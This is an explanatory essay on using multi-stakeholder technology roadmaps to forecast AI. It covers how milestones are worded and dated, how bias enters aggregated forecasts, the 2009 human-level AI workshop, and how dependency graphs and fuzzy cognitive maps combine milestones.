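# Multi-stakeholder technology roadmaps as a method of forecasting AI

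## What a multi-stakeholder roadmap is and how it differs from a forecast

A technology roadmap is a dated chart that links goals, the products or services that would meet them, and the capabilities those products or services need. Companies use roadmaps to plan their research. Governments and industry associations use them to steer whole technologies, including AI. A roadmap is multi-stakeholder when its content comes from many organisations in more than one sector. A sector here means a group of contributors with a similar position, such as developers, regulators, insurers, academics or unions. Because roadmaps carry dates, people also read them as forecasts, for instance of when driverless vehicles will be in ordinary use. Whether they should depends largely on how the dates were chosen.

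### The layout

*Roadmapping Roadmapping* (Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues, 2024) defines a roadmap as "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". Time runs from the past and present on the left to a long-term vision on the right. The content is stacked in three layers: the top layer covers why (trends, drivers and needs), the middle layer covers what (products or services and how well they must perform), and the bottom layer covers how (technology, money, skills and other enablers).

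The top layer of a roadmap for driverless buses might show a shortage of bus drivers and a government target for road deaths. The middle layer might show a shuttle on a private campus, then one city route with a safety driver aboard, then routes with no staff aboard. The bottom layer would hold sensors, remote-supervision centres, an approval procedure and an insurance product. Phaal and colleagues note that the layers typically stand for the perspectives of different stakeholders. The example shows why, since an engineer who can estimate when the sensors will be ready may know very little about the approval procedure.

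### From single firms to whole industries

Roadmapping developed inside single organisations. Kerr and Phaal's *Technology roadmapping* traces it to a 1963 NASA chart of space missions. The chart had no dates, but the engineers who presented it gave some rough ones, such as the latter half of the 1970s for a lunar base. In 1976 the aerospace firm Lockheed drew a layered chart for civil drones that already included certification, regulation and insurance. The electronics company Motorola developed its roadmaps in the mid-1970s to match research spending to product plans, and a 1987 article by Willyard and McClees made the practice famous. Motorola's version included a "minority report" for ideas that lacked consensus or a persuasive advocate. Philips published the market, product and technology layout in 1997, and in the same year a working group of 27 companies in EIRMA, a European association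 for industrial research managers, generalised it. By then industries had begun to make roadmaps jointly, most famously the semiconductor industry. Industry Canada, a government department, co-sponsored 40 roadmaps between 1995 and 2011, involving more than 2,700 companies and over 200 universities, institutes and associations.

### How people make one

*Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, is the standard account of the process and divides it into three phases.

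In the preparation phase, the people who will have to act on the roadmap agree that they need one, find a sponsor, and settle its scope and time horizon. In the development phase, working groups start from a need and work down to technologies. Garcia and Bray's example is an energy-efficient car:

1. The group sets targets for the product: 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005.
2. It names the technology areas that could help, such as materials and engine controls.
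3. It turns each target into a figure that engineers in that area can work to, such as the weight of the vehicle or the cycle time of the engine's processor.
4. It lists alternative technologies, estimates when each will mature, and recommends which to pursue.

In the follow-up phase a much larger group criticises the draft, the participants write an implementation plan, and somebody revises the roadmap at intervals.

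The 2005 target in this procedure comes from a need, before anyone has asked whether the technology will be ready, while the maturity dates come from engineers' estimates. EIRMA's guide, as Kerr and Phaal report it, distinguishes working backwards, in which a team fixes a target and looks for a way to reach it, from working forwards, in which the team starts with a technology and asks what it could make possible. EIRMA advised newcomers to begin by working backwards. A date that comes from working forwards at least resembles a forecast, but one set by working backwards may reflect little more than what the sponsors want. A single chart can show both kinds of date without marking which is which.

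### When the contributors are rivals

A manager can order two departments of a company to keep to the same date, but nobody can order competing firms, a ministry and a union to do so. In *Background paper on Technology Roadmaps (TRMs)*, a study for a United Nations climate technology committee, Londo, More and colleagues write that corporate planners control all or most of the resources their roadmap requires, while for public roadmaps stakeholder support "needs to be orchestrated". Public roadmaps therefore tend to have broader and sometimes vaguer objectives. Londo and colleagues reviewed more than 150 climate-technology roadmaps and found that almost half lacked even a clear vision or target.

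Garcia and Bray advise that industry should lead an industry-wide roadmap, with customers, suppliers, government and universities taking part. The group should keep to needs its members share, and "adversarial conditions must be avoided". Semiconductor firms, for example, cooperated on manufacturing methods while still competing on chip designs. Preparation alone can easily take six months, partly because the firms have to learn how to collaborate. The roadmap usually looks at least 10 to 15 years ahead, with intermediate points every three to five years. A trade association often coordinates the work. Sometimes the companies then write separate plans instead of a joint one.

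These rules make cooperation possible, but they probably reduce a roadmap's value as a forecast. A developer's real launch date is a commercial secret, and a group that avoids conflict has reason to be vague about the dates its members disagree on most. With AI, the sectors may also not share a need. For example, a bus drivers' union might join a roadmap for driverless buses hoping to slow them down.

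### Forecasts, scenarios, plans and Delphi surveys

A forecast describes what its author expects to happen, whether or not anyone wants it. Londo and colleagues call a roadmap normative because it sets out a desirable future and the actions that would lead there. McDowall and Eames (2006), in *Forecasts, scenarios, visions, backcasts and roadmaps to the hydrogen economy*, sorted 40 studies of hydrogen energy by type. The forecasters extrapolated trends, modelled costs or surveyed experts. The roadmap writers assumed that hydrogen was desirable and described the future only through targets and actions. Most of the roadmaps also served as advocacy, and McDowall and Eames cite earlier scholars' suggestion that many roadmaps create "unrealistically rosy expectations". Nobody in that review compared the roadmaps' dates with outcomes, so this remains a suspicion.

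Roadmaps and forecasts also overlap more than their definitions imply. Garcia and Bray list forecasting as one of three main uses of roadmapping, along with building consensus and coordinating research, and two of the hydrogen roadmaps contained market forecasts.

Scenarios are stories about several different futures, which planners use to test whether a strategy would survive in each. Scenario writers need not think a future likely or, in principle, desirable to include it, though McDowall and Eames found that many of the hydrogen scenario sets included a desirable one.

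A project plan is more detailed than a roadmap and commits people to a fixed outcome. Garcia and Bray regard the roadmap as a high-level strategy that still needs a plan of actual projects underneath it, and EIRMA expected users to keep changing the roadmap as circumstances changed. A roadmap can also include several possible paths. One chart in a 1977 report on fusion power, covering 1980 to 2008, overlays a cautious, an aggressive and an accelerated path.

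Delphi is a survey in rounds, in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. The organisers of a roadmap can use it to collect judgements for their dates. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), from the UK Government Office for Science, lists Delphi among the tools for finding out what is changing and roadmapping among those for deciding what to do.

### One entry, four readings

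The hypothetical roadmap entry "driverless buses in ten cities by 2032" has no verb, and a reader can supply at least four different ones.

| Reading | The entry in full | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | We want ten cities to have driverless buses by 2032. | The goal is unwise or out of reach, or the contributors miss it. |
| Promise | We, the operators, will run them in ten cities by 2032. | The operators break their word. |
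| Prediction | We expect ten cities to have them by 2032. | The tenth city comes earlier or later, or never. |
| Condition | If parliament passes the law by 2028, ten cities will have them by 2032. | The law passes in time and the buses still do not come. |

If 2032 ends with driverless buses in four cities, contributors who meant the target as a goal have fallen short, but they have not said anything false. The target may even have been useful, if there would otherwise have been only one city. The target can be read as a promise only if someone made that promise. Londo and colleagues' definition of a roadmap does include stakeholders "who commit to their roles", but each can keep a separate commitment and the total can still fall short. For example, the developer could deliver a working bus and the regulator could approve it, but six city councils could decide not to buy.

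The prediction was wrong, and its error can be measured once the tenth city gets its buses. This error, called slippage, is the actual date minus the forecast date, so it would be four years if that happened in 2036. If the contributors had attached a probability, say 60%, one miss would prove little, and a fair judgement would need many entries. The conditional reading is the hardest to prove wrong. If parliament passed the law in 2030, the entry remains untested, and contributors who did not write down their conditions beforehand can nearly always find one that was not met.

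It would be unfair to call people bad forecasters for missing a date they set as a goal. The slippage is still worth measuring, because a minister or an investor who sees 2032 on the chart may well budget for 2032, but it should be read as a delay in reaching a goal rather than as a forecasting error. A published goal can also attract money and effort that help to meet its date, in which case a small slippage is partly a sign of good coordination.

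### What the date refers to

Even a plain prediction can mislead if readers disagree about what event it describes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. Capability begins when a system that can do the task first exists, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when people build that capability into widely used products or workflows. Societal transformation begins when large-scale effects appear in productivity, employment or security.

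For the buses, capability might mean completing a test route without human intervention. Deployment would mean carrying paying passengers in a stated number of cities, with a legal permit and no staff aboard. Transformation might mean a measurable fall in the number of bus drivers. The dates of these milestones can be far apart. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at human level) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

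People disagree about how long the gaps between capability and deployment last. After American factories began to adopt electricity, productivity gains across the sector took another two to four decades, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Neither case shows how long the gaps will be for AI in general, because software spreads over existing networks, while a bus needs a depot, a permit and an insurer. A developer may therefore predict very well when a capability will arrive and still predict its deployment poorly, since deployment depends on decisions made by people in other sectors.

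### Bias, random error and shared bias

That is one reason to ask several sectors for dates. Whether it works depends on the kind of error they make. Random error scatters in both directions, while bias leans one way on average. Suppose the tenth city really does get its driverless buses in 2036, and compare two panels of five forecasters:

| | Forecasts | Average | Average slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
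| Random error only | 2033, 2035, 2036, 2037, 2039 | 2036 | 0 years |
| Random error plus shared bias | 2029, 2031, 2032, 2033, 2035 | 2032 | +4 years |

The forecasts are equally scattered in both rows. In the top row, individual forecasts miss by 1.6 years on average, but the errors cancel and the panel's average date is exactly right. In the bottom row, all the forecasts are shifted four years early. Averaging doesn't remove this shared bias, and adding a hundred more forecasters with the same bias would only make the panel look more certain of 2032.

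Writing $d_i$ for the slippage of contributor $i$, one can split it into parts:

$$d_i = b + s_i + e_i$$

Here $b$ is the bias that all contributors share, $s_i$ is the additional bias of the contributor's own sector, and $e_i$ is random error. If the random errors are independent, their effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the number of contributors, so a typical error of three years falls to one year with nine people. Averaging does not reduce $b$, and it cancels the sector biases only if they point in different directions and the weights are right.

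Sarma and colleagues write that aggregation "theoretically cancels individual biases", but it may not cancel biases that members of a group share. Suppose the correct year is 2036, developers average 2032, and unions average 2040. Weighting the two groups equally gives 2036, but with three developers for every union member the average is 2034, two years early. If the unions also lean early and average 2034, equal weights give 2033, which is one year closer than the developers' average but still three years early.

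Panelists can also be chosen for their forecasting record, regardless of sector. Superforecasters are people, usually generalists, with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the combined forecasts of skilled generalists matched or beat those of experts on well-specified questions. A mixed-sector roadmap therefore has to be compared with a panel of superforecasters as well as with developers working alone.

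GO-Science advises officials that diversity of opinion and perspective "will bring a more robust outcome". This advice can be tested against evidence for dates of AI deployment. Contributions from several sectors may make the dates less biased, or the sectors may mostly be biased in the same direction.

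## Milestones on AI roadmaps: what they state and how they are dated

Researchers can measure the bias in a roadmap's dates only if its milestones are resolvable, meaning that outsiders could agree on whether and when each one happened. Small differences in a milestone's wording can greatly change its forecast date. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Framing the question differently can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

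### Rewriting a vague milestone

A milestone works as a forecast if it has a named event, a threshold, a source for judging whether it happened, and a probability for each of several dates. The five-year milestone for autonomous vehicles in *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) illustrates the problem with lacking these. It states that the vehicles will be able to drive "in any modern town or city with clearly lit and marked roads" about as safely as a human driver.

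Suppose two people had tried to settle this in 2018. One could have pointed to cars driving themselves in tests on public roads, and the other to any town where no such car had ever driven. The wording gives no way to choose between them. It can be repaired in four steps:

1. Name an event. "Able to drive" describes an ability, which people can only infer from what a car does. An event would be a company carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff may advise the car but may not steer it.
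2. Set a threshold. No company can try every town, so "any modern town" becomes at least 20 American cities of more than 200,000 people. "About as safely" becomes no more injury crashes per million miles than human drivers had in the same cities, over 12 months in a row.
3. Name a source. Operating permits show where the companies run, and the road-safety regulator's crash figures settle the rest. If the regulator stops publishing those figures, a panel of three outsiders, named in advance, decides.
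4. Replace the single year with probabilities. The contributors might give 10% by the end of 2018, 35% by the end of 2023 and 60% by the end of 2028. The remaining 40% covers later dates and never.

The repaired milestone reads: "Companies have carried paying passengers for 12 months, with nobody in the driver's seat, in at least 20 American cities of more than 200,000 people, with no more injury crashes per million miles than human drivers had there." The source and the probabilities appear beside it.

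With these (invented) numbers, the contributors put a 25% chance on the five years from 2024 to 2028, since 60% minus 35% is 25%. One can also read off the median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the probability rises in a straight line between the end of 2023 and the end of 2028, the median is the end of

$$2023 + 5 \times \frac{0.50 - 0.35}{0.60 - 0.35} = 2026$$

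Readers can then measure slippage from 2026. If a roadmap gives "2018" with no explanation, the date could be someone's best guess or the earliest date they thought possible, and readers should judge the forecast differently in each case if the event came in 2024.

The repair has two drawbacks. Step 1 turned a capability milestone into a deployment milestone, so the date now also depends on permits and customers. The new wording is also narrower. A company could meet the threshold by picking 20 sunny cities with wide streets, even if its cars could not drive in snow.

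### Dates at five, ten and fifteen years

The robotics roadmap began in 2006, when senior American roboticists asked for support from the Computing Community Consortium, a programme of the Computing Research Association. According to *A National Roadmap for Robotics* (Christensen, 2009), more than 140 people from industry, national laboratories and universities took part in four workshops for the first edition in the summer of 2008. The organisers selected participants through an open call for proposals of about two pages. After the workshops, the organisers wrote up the results and invited comments, first from the participants and later from the wider research community.

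In a talk about the project, Christensen listed what the analysis of each area covered: economic and social drivers, the capabilities that applications needed, research challenges, and "5, 10 and 15 year" horizons. The horizons were thus part of the template, and they stayed in use through the later editions, which came out in 2013, 2016 and 2020 (Wright, 2020, *Robotics Roadmap for US Robotics*). When the organisers invited short position papers for the 2020 edition, they asked for a "five-to-10-year perspective", according to The Robot Report.

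Contributors answered the question "What will be possible in five years?" rather than "When will this be possible?" Someone who expects a capability in seven years has to enter it under five years or ten. Even a contributor with perfect foresight who always chose the nearer slot could misdate a milestone by up to two and a half years.

The choice of contributors may matter more than the rounding. More than 160 people worked on the 2013 edition, in five workshops that mixed industrial users, academics and government programme managers. The Computing Research Association's *A Roadmap for US Robotics* lists only 11 researchers for the first edition, all from universities. Their stated aim was to direct basic research towards the problems that would let American companies lead in deploying robots, but the Computing Community Consortium (2024) reported in the latest edition that the United States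 had slipped from fourth to tenth place in the adoption of industrial robots since 2009. The first edition led to a federal funding programme, the National Robotics Initiative. People who hope to receive research money have some reason to choose dates near enough to interest a funder, though nobody has shown that this happened here.

The manufacturing chapter of the 2013 edition gives some quite precise milestones. Engineers should be able to set up basic assembly-line operations for a new product in under 24 hours within five years, in one eight-hour shift within ten, and in one hour within fifteen. Factories should recycle 10%, then 25%, then 75% of raw materials. The chapter also lists, in the same format, an after-school robotics programme in every public secondary school within five years. A reader could take the assembly times as predictions, but the schools entry is clearly a goal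 for education policy.

Brundage (2015), citing the 2013 robotics edition among others, complained in *Modeling Progress in AI* that roadmaps of this sort "rarely feature detailed methodological information" and often seem to rely on intuition to place milestones at 5, 10 and 15 years. This matters for forecasting because, in the studies Brundage reviewed, predictions about AI based on explicit models generally did better than those based on intuition.

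The manufacturing chapter supports Brundage's criticism about dates. Christensen and three colleagues wrote it after a workshop in October 2012. Under the heading "The Process", they explain how they worked from applications to the capabilities those would need and then to basic technologies, but not why they placed one-hour set-up at 15 years rather than 10 or 25. Brundage's other criticism, that the milestones are typically qualitative, is only partly fair here, because the chapter includes set-up times and recycling rates. In their defence, the writers call the milestones "examples" and make the whole vision depend on "appropriate investments". They were describing what the field could achieve with funding, so their dates are closer to conditional estimates than to predictions.

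Brundage knew of no detailed roadmap for AI, as opposed to robotics. In 2019 the Computing Community Consortium and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a 20-year roadmap for AI research. A decade earlier, a much smaller group had tried to map the way to human-level AI but did not arrive at any dates.

### The 2009 workshop on human-level AI

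Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised the meeting at the University of Tennessee in October 2009 to set milestones along an agreed path from the AI of the day to human-level artificial general intelligence. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019) report in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* that only 13 experts took part, all chosen because human-level AI was their main research subject. The roadmap therefore drew on one small research community.

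*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) is the participants' own account of the roadmap. At first the group had no clear starting point or agreed destination. For the destination, they adopted a criterion from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of the field, that machines should be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay. For the rest of the roadmap, they turned to child development and drew a grid from two psychological theories.

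The vertical axis follows Jean Piaget's four stages. Infants learn to perceive and move, and from about two they form mental images and use language. From about six they can reason about classes and numbers, and in adolescence about hypothetical events. The horizontal axis follows Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised the social side of development. Children turn speech into silent thought, do with help what they cannot yet do alone, and learn to use the tools of their culture, such as books and calculators. A milestone near the top right of the grid demands both advanced reasoning and considerable engagement with other people and their culture.

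The participants placed seven scenarios on this grid, each combining tasks with an environment:

| Scenario | What the system has to do |
|---|---|
| General video-game learning | Learn many games, including some its developers have never seen, using only picture, sound and controller |
| Preschool learning | Think in ways similar to a young child in a real or virtual preschool |
| Story and scene comprehension | Retell a story in another form, such as a film sequence, or put a film sequence into words |
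| Reading comprehension | Work through the grade-school reading curriculum and pass its tests |
| School learning | Study in a real high-school class through an on-screen avatar |
| Wozniak test | Enter a stranger's home and make coffee |
| Nilsson's employment test | Be able to do most of the tasks that people do for pay |

The Wozniak test, named after Steve Wozniak of Apple, who doubted that a robot would ever pass it, comes closest to being resolvable. The robot has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it, and the householder must have no connection with the team. In the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, the participant who proposed the test argues that programming a robot for every kitchen would be prohibitively expensive, so a robot could economically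 pass only by learning. Even this scenario doesn't state how often the robot must succeed, and making one cup in one house is a very different achievement from succeeding in 95 houses out of 100.

Adams and colleagues deliberately left out the routes between the milestones. Researchers who build robots that develop as children do tend to start with perception and movement, while those who work from formal logic tend to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favoured one camp, and the group thought cooperation was more important than setting an order. They also left scoring individual tasks for later work.

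The organisers had hoped for something like a road and were disappointed. They ended up comparing the problem to a mountain range, where many paths lead to the peak and nobody at the bottom can tell which is easiest. According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, the participants had trouble agreeing on much because they tended to advocate roadmaps that matched their own research.

That tendency also matters for roadmaps that do have dates. A researcher who has devoted a career to one route presumably expects it to reach the goal fairly soon. A group of such researchers could therefore share a bias toward thinking the goal is near, even if they disagree about everything else.

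### How much of the 2009 map is done

Ten years after the workshop, Gruetzemacher and Paradice judged that AI had arguably completed about half the map, measuring by area. Advances in game-playing called 43.75% of the map into question, and better language models brought the total to just over 50%. They added that it would be equally extreme to treat these figures as a realistic measure of progress or to dismiss them.

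The caution was wise, because the video-game share is generous. The cited advances include AlphaStar, which mastered one game, StarCraft II, and a program for the board game Go. The scenario explicitly required the ability to learn a wide range of video games, including some new to the developers. Area is also an odd unit, since it depends on how large a box the participants happened to draw for each scenario.

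In a companion paper, *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI* (2019), the same two researchers call the amount of true progress "debatable" but still consider the 2009 map a much better guide than forecasts had been. That comparison seems hard to score because the map has no dates. They propose a new exercise in which 15 to 20 experts would map possible technologies on a wall, connect them with ribbon, and vote on the most plausible milestones. Their agenda doesn't include dating the milestones either.

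AI systems have now met the reading scenario. The language models of 2019 could manage elementary comprehension, and in 2025 an OpenAI model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The medal also covers much of the academic side of the school scenario. But Adams and colleagues wanted the avatar's classmates to rate its social behaviour too, which a mathematics contest does not test. The medal is not evidence about making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen either. Nilsson's test is the hardest to settle because it depends on which paid tasks machines could do, and people can disagree about that long before any employer has tried using machines for those tasks.

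### Why capability milestones expire

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems, give roadmap milestones exact scores that anyone can look up, but they can go out of date before a roadmap is revised. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems all score near the maximum and the test no longer separates them. Nearly four years passed between two consecutive editions of the US robotics roadmap, so a benchmark could appear and saturate between them without ever helping the people who plan from the roadmap.

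Some of this speed is real progress, and some comes from test questions leaking into the training data and developers tuning their systems to the test. If a roadmap's contributors expect a benchmark score in 2030 and a system reaches it in 2027, the slippage is minus three years and they look too pessimistic, but the ability they meant the score to represent may still arrive after 2030.

A benchmark stays useful longer if the evaluators use new questions every month or keep the questions secret. A milestone tied to a changing test has to specify which version counts and what happens if the evaluators retire it.

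Precise wording makes it easier to judge whether a milestone has been reached, but it also makes the milestone easier to reach without the progress it was meant to indicate. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), which draws on interviews with 25 researchers, reports a similar problem with red lines, the thresholds that should trigger a strong response from governments or developers. A forecasting researcher said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it should capture. The milestone of 20 sunny cities has the same weakness. A roadmap can reduce the problem by pairing a benchmark with a deployment milestone, since satisfying customers and regulators is harder than passing a test.

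### Milestones for automated AI research

Field and colleagues conducted their interviews in August and September 2025, and most also covered signs that AI was beginning to automate AI research. Eleven of the interviewees worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the other five came from industry and nonprofits. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the counts below are only a guide to what such researchers watch for.

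Coding ability was mentioned most often, eight times. One professor's milestone was a model that writes 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Five mentions concerned what Field and colleagues call existence proofs, single demonstrations that need not be reliable, such as an AI system training a model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) with very little human help. Three concerned a measured increase in researchers' productivity, for example a tenfold increase. Other suggestions included a new training method that an AI system both proposes and verifies at large scale, and the point at which people can no longer understand how a model works.

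One of these milestones came with a method for dating it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the work takes skilled people. A researcher at a leading company took the length at which agents succeed half the time, assumed that it doubles every four months, and guessed that 40-hour tasks were about five doublings away. Five doublings would take 20 months, which is spring 2027 when counted from the time of the interviews. If each doubling took six months, the date would be early 2028.

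This is much closer to what Brundage asked for than a milestone assigned to a 15-year period. Readers can see which assumption produces the date and replace it. It also includes the event, the threshold and the source. Only the probabilities are missing, and a weighted range of doubling times would supply them.

The tenfold productivity gain is harder to use as a milestone, although it may be closer to what people want to know. Only the companies can measure it directly, and they may not publish the result. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. A roadmap that includes such a milestone needs an agreement with the companies, made before the milestone's date, about what they will report.

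## How dependencies between milestones are drawn and computed

Forecasting when a service will start requires working out how the milestones on its roadmap depend on one another, as well as estimating a date for each. A driverless bus service, for example, needs a working vehicle, a law that permits it and an insurer willing to cover it, so it can start only when all three are in place.

A dependency is a link between two milestones in which progress on one enables, speeds up or is necessary for the other. A dependency graph is the network of milestones, with arrows for these links. Some roadmaps, such as the UK plan for self-driving vehicles, link their milestones, but the 2009 workshop on human-level AI left out the routes between its milestones. Arrows alone are not enough to compute a date because people use them to mean different things.

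### Four kinds of link

| Link | Example | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Required for | The law forbids buses without staff, so no service can start until parliament changes it. | The service cannot come before the law. |
| Speeds up | A public test track would shorten the developer's work, but the developer could manage without one. | Without the track, the bus comes later. |
| One of several routes to | A city could get permission through a new national law or through a local exemption. | The earliest route counts. |
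| Driven by the same cause | A fatal crash would delay both the law and the insurance, even if neither depended on the other. | The two dates tend to be early together or late together. |

Contributors easily miss the last kind of dependency because nobody lists a crash as a milestone. Without an arrow between the law and the insurance, the two look independent on the chart.

Suppose the technology, the law and the insurance are each 70% likely to arrive by 2030, and the service requires all three. If they are independent, the chance of having all three by then is

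$$0.7 \times 0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.343$$

or about 34%. If they move together completely, so that either all three arrive by 2030 or none does, the chance is 70%. Most real cases probably lie in between. Say there is a 75% chance of avoiding a serious crash, in which case each milestone is 90% likely, and each is only 10% likely after a crash. Each is still 70% likely overall (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), but the chance of all three is now 55%.

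If the three were independent alternative routes and any one were enough, the chance would be 97%, since failure would require all three to fail. The same three estimates can therefore give a forecast of 34%, 55%, 70% or 97%, depending only on how they are linked.

Confusing "speeds up" with "required for" usually causes a smaller error, but these errors add up over many milestones. A service might be 60% likely if a law passes and 30% likely if it doesn't, because some cities would grant exemptions. If the law is 70% likely to pass, the service is 51% likely overall. A contributor who marks the law as required leaves out the exemptions and gets 42%.

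### Why the latest date on the chart can be too early

Now suppose the contributors give dates instead of chances, and each milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time between the start of 2026 and the start of 2034. The median for each is the start of 2030. Someone looking at a chart with all three milestones at 2030 would naturally expect the service in 2030 too. But if the milestones are independent, the chance that all three have arrived by then is only 12.5%. The median for the service is the time $t$ at which

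$$\left(\frac{t-2026}{8}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{2}$$

which gives $t \approx 2032.3$, or spring 2032. With six required milestones instead of three, it would be early 2033. If the three moved together completely, it would stay at 2030.

The engineer, the legislator and the insurer in this example each gave an unbiased median, but the chart is still more than two years early because whoever drew it took the latest of those medians. Averaging more forecasts of each milestone would not correct this error. The roadmap's makers have to keep the whole range of dates for each milestone and combine the ranges according to the links between milestones.

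### Finding the milestones that support many others

In *Artificial Canaries*, a 2024 chapter first published as a journal article in 2021, Cremer and Whittlestone propose a three-step method for experts to draw such a graph for AI. The aim is to find early warning signs, which they call canaries after the birds miners used to detect bad air.

1. The organisers choose an event, such as a research breakthrough or a harmful use of AI, and ask varied experts for milestones on the way to it. They ask only about things each expert knows. A machine learning researcher describes the limits of the methods he or she uses every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines lack. The organisers then turn each limitation into a milestone: overcoming it. They might begin with interviews and check the results in a larger survey.
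2. The experts draw causal arrows between the milestones. Each expert can draw a graph alone before a moderated discussion produces a shared one, or the group can draw it together and vote where it cannot agree. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A allows further progress on B. The group may make it more precise, for instance by stating that B is impossible without A.
3. The experts pick out the canaries. These are milestones with many outgoing arrows, or bottlenecks that block the way to something important and have no route around them.

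Cremer and Whittlestone illustrate the method with two cases. The first is a hypothetical case about using AI to manipulate voters. The organisers would interview people who run online political campaigns about what holds them back. They might say that people stop chatting with a social media bot once they notice it is a bot. Language researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the advances that could make bots more convincing. Sentiment analysis, in which software judges the feelings expressed in a text, might turn out to be a canary.

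The second case concerns high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the main mental abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Here they had real material, because Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from several disciplines about the limitations of machine learning. The two researchers drew the arrows themselves, however, and call the result "far from definitive". They found three candidates:

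- representations that separate the parts of an input and let a system treat them as variables, which they thought would support grammar, mathematics, concept formation and flexible memory;
- flexible memory, which would help a system keep learning and revise old interpretations;
- the ability to reason about things that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

They describe the method as a prototype. They value it mainly for the deliberation among experts, but neither illustration includes such deliberation. They expect a varied group to produce a better map, which is plausible, but the illustrations do not test this.

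A more basic limitation for forecasting is that the arrows have no dates. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest adding timescales in future work, partly because a canary is little use if the next milestone follows within weeks. The number of arrows also depends on how finely the experts divide the milestones, and a newly discovered link can turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. The milestone "flexible memory" would need a more precise definition before forecasters could judge whether it had been reached. In a graph made up only of capabilities, abilities that improve through a common cause can also look as if one unlocked another. For example, developers have since improved the grammar, mathematics and abstract reasoning of language models all at once, largely by training bigger models on more data.

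### Mapping many pathways

Gruetzemacher and Paradice's ribbons on a wall come from a related technique called scenario network mapping. *Scenario Network Mapping* (List, 2007) contrasts it with three kinds of scenario planning that are more standard. Traditional exercises produce two to eight scenarios, whereas a scenario network typically has 30 to 50, each forming part of a pathway. About 20 people build the network in workshops lasting several days.

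Participants supply short descriptions of possible developments and the causal links between them. The result is a picture of many pathways, without probabilities or dates. Each scenario is complete in itself, but it is also part of something larger and made up of smaller things. For example, a driverless route in one city is part of a national change in public transport and includes a depot, a permit and a team of remote supervisors.

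The technique is probably most useful for finding alternative routes, since a group that can keep 50 scenarios has less reason to discard unusual ones. Gruetzemacher and Paradice prefer it for mapping paths to human-level AI. They also note that planners normally use such techniques for external influences on a technology, such as markets and the pace of research in related fields, rather than for its technical parts. That makes the technique a more natural fit for a deployment roadmap than for mapping paths to human-level AI.

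### Fuzzy cognitive maps

In a fuzzy cognitive map, contributors also put numbers on the arrows. They supply a list of concepts, a starting value for each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present), and a weight between −1 and 1 for each causal link. A computer then updates all the values again and again until they settle or start to repeat. Adigun, Panda and Kosko (2026), in *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps*, give the update rule as

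$$C_j(t+1) = \Phi\left(\sum_i C_i(t)\, e_{ij}\right)$$

where $C_i(t)$ is the value of concept $i$ at step $t$, $e_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$, and $\Phi$ is a function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The new value of a concept is thus the sum of the influences on it, squeezed into that range.

A small example has three concepts: a permissive law, insurance cover and buses in service. The law encourages insurance (0.8) and buses (0.4), insurance encourages buses (0.5), and the success of the buses increases support for the law (0.5). To keep the arithmetic easy, $\Phi$ sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. At the start, only the law is in place.

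In the first step, insurance becomes 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 and buses become 1 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.4. The law becomes 0 × 0.5 = 0, because buses started at 0. In the second step, the law becomes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, insurance becomes 0 × 0.8 = 0, and buses become 0 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

A law that vanishes after one step is a strange model of a law. The reason is that this rule has no memory: a concept keeps its value only if other concepts support it. *Interpretable Synthetic Medical Tabular Data Generation for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) uses another common rule, which adds the concept's own previous value to the sum. With the same cut-offs, the two rules give very different results:

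| | Law | Insurance | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Without memory, step 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Without memory, step 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| With memory, step 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| With memory, step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the calculation continues, the first rule moves all three values towards zero, while the second keeps them at one. An analyst using the first rule would therefore report that the buses disappear, and one using the second would report that they become fully established, even though the contributors' arrows and weights are the same. The steps also don't correspond to years, so the map shows the direction of change but not when it will happen.

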